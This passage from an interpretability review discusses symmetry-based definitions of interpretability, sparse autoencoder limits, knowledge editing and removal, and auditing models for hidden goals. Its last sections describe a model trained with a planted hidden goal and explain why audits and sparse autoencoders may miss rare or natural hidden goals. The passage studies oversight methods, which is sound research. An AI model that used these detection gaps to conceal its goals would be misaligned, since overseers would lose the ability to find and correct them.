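A third position makes interpretability depend on the person who has to understand the model. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions don't explain how to test for interpretability or design for it. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation:

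- **Inference equivariance:** the user can translate an input into familiar terms, apply a mental model, and get the same answer as by running the real model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance:** a much smaller description of the input preserves everything relevant to the output.
- **Concept closure invariance:** translation between the model's terms and the user's preserves their meaning, so a term and its translation apply to the same objects.
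- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

The refund network can meet these conditions even though it stores only u. A user who thinks in terms of mood and topic can predict every decision with the rule s + t > 1.5. Reducing a review to u preserves everything relevant to refunds and makes the prediction easier to check. Checking every possible input is infeasible even for images of ten by ten black or white pixels, since there are about 10³⁰ of them. However, an interpreter who translates u as "anger" violates concept closure, because the reviews with high u are not the same as the angry ones. "Unhappiness plus topic" would be an acceptable translation.

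By this standard, interpretability does not require recovering the true variables separately. Recovering them is also not enough, because a user may have no concept that corresponds to a correctly recovered variable. Whether something is interpretable can also depend on the user, which is reasonable if one user is a statistician and another has no mathematical training. If the user's rule gives the right answer for every possible input, it will keep working when some kinds of input become more common, provided the user can still translate the inputs correctly.

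But a rule can predict every output and still misdescribe the computation, because rules that give the same outputs can have different intermediate steps. Barbiero and colleagues accept that predicting outputs is not enough, and their fourth condition concerns whether the user understands the model's internal behaviour. This condition is useful for designing new models, but harder to apply to a finished language model whose structure nobody designed to be understood. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, with three requirements for users of limited capacity: alignment with their concepts, formal interaction, and reasoning within their limits.

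### What different uses demand

Generating hypotheses requires the least of an interpretation, because people test each hypothesis before relying on it. The interpretation may fail to suggest some true hypotheses, but testing can catch the false ones.

Monitoring a known behaviour requires a signal that stays accurate as conditions change. The signal needn't be unique or give control over the behaviour. When labelled examples are available, the results of Kantamneni and colleagues favour a classifier trained directly on the activations. Nanda and colleagues mention one partial exception: SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. Labelled examples are harder to collect for reasoning that a model never writes down.

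Researchers are developing ways to read the concepts involved in such reasoning from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such method, the J++ lens. In their evaluations, it reveals the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. They judge the tool by its results, as pragmatists recommend, but they want it to reveal variables that the network actually uses. For this kind of monitoring, getting useful results and finding those variables are largely the same goal.

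Editing knowledge is more demanding, because an edit has to change the targeted behaviour without affecting anything else. Testing other facts can reveal side effects, but only on the facts someone thought to test. Success on an editing benchmark is also weak evidence that the features are real, since SAEs whose directions stay close to random ones can score about as well.

Removing knowledge is a further problem because the network may store it in more than one place. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word. This lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layer conditions. But with one family of SAEs, the word recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. Deleting a feature with the right label may leave most of the corresponding knowledge intact. A feature's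 causal importance also depended on the family of SAEs, even for the same language model, so a result from one family may not apply to another.

Certifying that a model has no hidden goal is the most demanding use, since it requires evidence that a search would have found such a goal if there were one. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to uncover it. SAEs can help with this task, but Nanda and colleagues point out that the researchers had a data set in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. They consider it highly unclear whether those solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

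How much assurance an audit gives depends heavily on its detection rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 80 of them with no false alarms. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 have a hidden goal, or about 2%. If the audit finds only 20 of the 100, then 80 of the 980 that pass have one, or about 8%. An auditor could in principle give useful assurance without recovering any true variables, but would need to know the detection rate for goals that arise naturally. Exercises with planted goals don't provide this rate, because natural goals may be harder to find.

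A complete list of the network's variables would help, since an auditor could search it for signs of a goal. Current methods are far from providing one. SAEs tend to miss rare features, so they could easily miss a goal that becomes active only in rare circumstances. Methods with stronger guarantees can miss such a goal too. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, can recover only the concepts that change between the texts in their training pairs, so they would miss a goal that none of those texts activate, even if every assumption behind their guarantees held.
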